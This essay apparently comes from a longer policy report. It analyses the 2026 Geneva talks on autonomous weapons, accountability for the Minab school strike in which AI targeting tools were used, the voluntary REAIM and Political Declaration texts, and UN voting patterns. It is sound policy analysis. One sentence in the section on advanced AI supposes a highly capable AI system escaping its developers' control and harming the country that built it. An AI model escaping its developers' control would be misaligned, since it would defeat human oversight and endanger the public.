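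Ruling out the machine as a defendant leaves open which person is responsible. Panama's delegate argued on 1 September that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible if a weapon's operation led to a violation or a war crime. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had told the March session that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. The group welcomed the paragraph on interfaces and training because it helps users understand their systems, and emphasised that chains of command and control must always be human.

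Panama's argument is more convincing for punishment than for compensation. Convicting an officer who had no real control over a weapon would be unfair, regardless of the wording of a diplomatic text. But it would be fair to make a state pay for the same harm, because the state chose to use the weapon and can afford to pay.

Investigators would also need evidence. On 2 September a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said that "traceable", a word negotiators later deleted, generally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. A log could therefore show that the munition mistook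 the ambulance for a truck, but a court would still have to decide who was responsible.

Ukraine argued the same day that the duties to suppress and investigate violations reflect customary law and are not purely internal matters. The chair, In den Bosch, gave some weight to the opposing view when presenting the 3 September draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that both paragraphs now better reflected states' varying obligations, and that the second contained only what was needed, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

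Before the text was adopted, Turkey said that it reads "must" in several paragraphs, including 41 and 42, as adding no new duties, according to the United Nations transcript. If the paragraphs kept their order from the drafts, these two cover continuing responsibility and individual accountability, and Turkey's reading would leave the obstacles in the ambulance case in place. The text also places few direct obligations on the companies developing autonomous capabilities, according to Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Dutch research institute HCSS.

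### The school in Minab

Responsibility can be hard to establish even when a person approves each attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, reportedly killing between 150 and 175 people, most of them children. President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-type Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. The Washington Post (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that by 11 March a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because it had used outdated targeting data.

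According to the news aggregator Particle News, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strike that hit a school in Iran. Particle News also cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016. Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures would have had little reason for doubt.

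Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review later gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes: flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this account, but its headline overstates the role of AI, which was one of several contributing factors. The officials' account is compatible with the earlier one, because relying too much on software is a human failing.

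The suppliers have said less. The Pentagon's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made no such claim about Claude, and said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

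Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or whether an officer took it from an existing list. There is also no public account of what the person who approved the strike saw or how long that person had to decide. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026).

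If the officer trusted an old database entry, a war crimes prosecution would be difficult because, as in the ambulance case, the officer would have lacked intent or knowledge. The case against the United States as a state looks stronger under the rule of precautions, since it seems feasible to have checked a building that had been a school for a decade. Operational logs might show whether software contributed to the error, but the September elements would not apply to a strike that a person approved.

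## What do the talks, the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration show about governing AI?

Governments sign general principles on military AI more readily than binding rules, and recently the United States and China have declined to sign some of the principles too. It is harder to say how much this applies to AI outside the armed forces, because the Geneva talks stalled partly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

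### The voluntary texts

Two voluntary initiatives cover military AI in general, including software like Maven that only recommends targets. One is a series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Companies and academics attend them alongside governments. The other is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States wrote and launched at the first summit.

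Each REAIM summit produced a text. The Call to Action from The Hague (2023) asks for safeguards and human oversight, and affirms that people remain responsible for decisions when they use AI. The Blueprint for Action from Seoul (2024) adds testing, measures on human judgment and control over the use of force, and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pathways to Action, which REAIM published after the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, is the most practical. It invites states to test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting and establish clear chains of command. It says decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgment. It also asks states to anticipate advances, up to artificial superintelligence, that may outpace the methods for checking such systems.

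More than 50 states endorsed the first REAIM summit's text and more than 60 endorsed the second's, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. At the third summit, in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present signed at first, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. China and the United States both endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Russia has endorsed none of them. RSIS links the drop in endorsements to the summit's postponement from 2025 and to worsening American relations with both China and Europe, and notes that the meeting closed without plans for a fourth summit.

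The 45 governments that endorsed REAIM's principles include the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, which pressed for a treaty, are not among them. Endorsing the principles is therefore a poor guide to whether a government would accept a treaty.

Under the Political Declaration, states should review new weapons for legality, test systems throughout their service life, train users against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and every use should fall within a responsible human chain of command. The declaration does not require a person to approve an attack. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause when it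 revised the text in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not.

| | September 2026 elements | REAIM texts | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous weapons | All military AI | All military AI and autonomy |
| Decision-support software | Outside the basic description | Covered, and named in the 2026 text | Covered |
| Human role | "Control and human judgment" | Human involvement that suits the context | Senior oversight and a human chain of command |
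| Legal force | None yet; possible basis for an instrument | None | None |
| Support | Adopted by consensus in a body of 128 parties | Over 50, over 60, then 45 states | 58 states by late 2024 |
| Outside checks on compliance | None | None | None |

The Geneva text is the only one of these texts that Russia, China and the United States all allowed to pass in 2026, and it is the narrowest. The voluntary texts cover the kind of decision that led to the Minab strike, which a person approved. But the United States didn't endorse the A Coruña text, which includes audit trails and incident reports, and no other government can use the Political Declaration to make the Pentagon publish its findings.

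### How durable is a voluntary commitment?

American commitments on autonomous weapons rest on national policy. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its policy within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September, around when the deadline fell, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*.

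The delay in issuing the revised policy is weak evidence of what it will contain. The requirement for human judgment had already lasted through three changes of president, and the revised policy may keep it. But the Pentagon can rewrite the policy without consulting the states that joined Washington's declaration. American policy on landmines shows how quickly such promises can change. Barack Obama restricted anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula in 2014, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022.

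### Votes without a veto

The UN General Assembly adopts non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. No single state can block them, so the votes show positions that the consensus rule in Geneva tends to hide.

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes first each year. In 2024 it approved the resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In 2025 the committee's vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots reported. The full General Assembly then adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In that resolution, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 support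 stood at 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Voting for such a resolution commits a government to less than joining a treaty would. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules, still about two thirds of the UN's members.

The United States changed its position on military AI more broadly. The 2024 resolution passed in committee by 165 to 2, with only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the full Assembly adopted a successor by 167 to 5, the United Nations reported, with the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voting against it. The American delegation called the successor a step on the "unwelcome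 and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The resolution had a modest practical effect. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that it led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject. On 30 October the First Committee mandated further dialogues in 2027 and 2028. States have not yet agreed on what policies they want from these talks or from REAIM, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026).

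France, the United Kingdom and the United States have accepted human control over nuclear weapons more easily in their own statements than in a UN resolution. In 2022 all three promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. All three countries voted against, as did Russia, according to the United Nations. The opponents may have disliked other parts of the resolution, which looked forward to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

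### The test-case argument

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in a 2020 essay that people who worry about catastrophic risk should care about autonomous weapons. One reason he gave was that an agreement on these weapons could set a precedent for governing more powerful AI.

The November result supports a gloomier version of that argument. States have discussed human control over killing since 2014, the idea is easy to explain and has wide support, and IHL already applies. If the major powers can't agree on binding rules even for this, they are unlikely to accept limits on the most capable AI systems, which could require them to give up far more. Max Tegmark, another founder of the institute, complained in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had decided it was "sufficient to just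 talk about the issue".

But in a statement that Løvold quotes, Tegmark also blamed the CCW's consensus principle for what the institute called an "empty agreement". If the procedure caused the failure, the Geneva talks are weaker evidence of attitudes to AI. The CCW had also failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996 and to open negotiations on cluster munitions in 2006, and neither dispute involved AI.

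The votes in New York make it hard to blame the consensus rule alone. The United States opposed three days of informal talks in a body where no state has a veto, and it did not join a non-binding text in A Coruña. This may reflect a single administration, since the American vote changed after Trump returned to office. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch sees an older pattern. She told the Post, as Yu relays, that Washington has also preferred voluntary guidelines to binding rules in debates on cyber operations and space. On either account, American policy is part of the cause, and it could affect civilian AI agreements too.

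Military advantage probably explains more. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that arms control depends on whether states find it desirable and feasible. States are more likely to give up a weapon that seems horrific and has little military value, and to trust an agreement if they can see whether others comply. Autonomous weapons are poor candidates for arms control. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that drones account for most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. Many of those drones have human pilots, but a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot still works when jamming cuts the radio link.

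If advanced AI and autonomous weapons posed similar dangers, the Geneva talks would suggest that limits on AI should be even harder to agree, because AI offers at least as much military advantage and a great deal of money besides. But an autonomous weapon that malfunctions mostly endangers people near the battlefield, while a highly capable AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it. Rivals have accepted limits when they feared for themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963. The statement by Biden and Xi fits that pattern. Whether the pattern would extend to AI depends on how seriously governments take the danger.

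Compliance is also hard to check. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a person's approval, and a software update can remove that requirement. Inspectors would need to see the code, which Turkey, for one, does not want to be obliged to share. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can observe, such as a system's physical features or the computing hardware behind it. This might work better for advanced AI than for weapons, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a drone can run its targeting software on a small processor. But the advantage shrinks as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

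In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas concludes from nuclear history that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a technology, and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. But Maas also expects many military AI systems to remain prone to accidents because of their complexity, and therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. States could agree to require human control and still not solve the technical problem of preventing these accidents.

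### What happened when states left the CCW

Treaty supporters have moved negotiations out of the CCW before. After its 1996 conference restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they finished it in less than a year. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW's efforts failed in 2006, and states adopted a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

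More than 160 states joined the landmine convention, and more than 110 joined the convention on cluster munitions. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the cluster munitions they had declared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, although the end of several wars helped too. The treaties may have influenced some outsiders, such as the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, which stopped making them in 2016.

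The effect weakened once large wars returned. Russia and Ukraine, both outside the cluster-munition treaty, have used cluster munitions widely since 2022, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Fear of Russia then led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave the landmine convention. They had to give formal notice and wait six months, which is more than a government must do to abandon a political declaration.

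A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could therefore still change what its members buy, sell and use. But it would be harder to make work than the ban on anti-personnel mines, because many armies already doubted the value of those mines in the 1990s, while autonomy is becoming more useful. And a state can destroy a stockpile of mines in front of witnesses, but has no comparable way to prove that it has removed a function from its software.

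These differences lend some weight to the case for staying in the CCW. At a 2025 briefing in New York, Robert in den Bosch preferred a slower consensus that included everyone to a "relatively quick fix" with little support among militarily significant states (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Tariq Rauf, formerly of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that a separate process depends on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to move if the CCW achieves little.

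Supporters could also work within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can have the UN Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is 65 parties, and Human Rights Watch had counted 70 in favour of negotiations by September. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus. Opponents would therefore probably claim a veto over adopting the protocol instead of over starting negotiations.

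### Civilian AI and the same absentees

Most civilian AI law excludes military uses. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance covers only non-military uses. A critic of the test-case argument can therefore treat the Geneva talks as a separate field with its own politics, although military and civilian AI share some technology. The Pentagon's targeting software reportedly ran Claude, a model Anthropic also sells to ordinary businesses.

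UN talks on civilian AI haven't been noticeably easier either. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). On 25 November another draft, on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, passed in committee by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolution on autonomous weapons had received more than twice as many votes in favour a few weeks earlier.

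Two days before that vote, António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). States had just missed the 2026 deadline he had set for autonomous weapons. A Secretary-General cannot enforce such deadlines, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Independent oversight would go beyond anything in the September elements, the REAIM texts or the Political Declaration.

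The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is closer to the REAIM model. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), the signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Israel sought the same "where appropriate" qualifier in Geneva.

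Unlike the CCW, the Paris Call lets companies make commitments directly, which makes sense when they build the systems and know most about them. But SIPRI warns that in military AI, governments that lack the expertise to judge what companies tell them can let industry shape the rules, even while keeping the formal power to decide.
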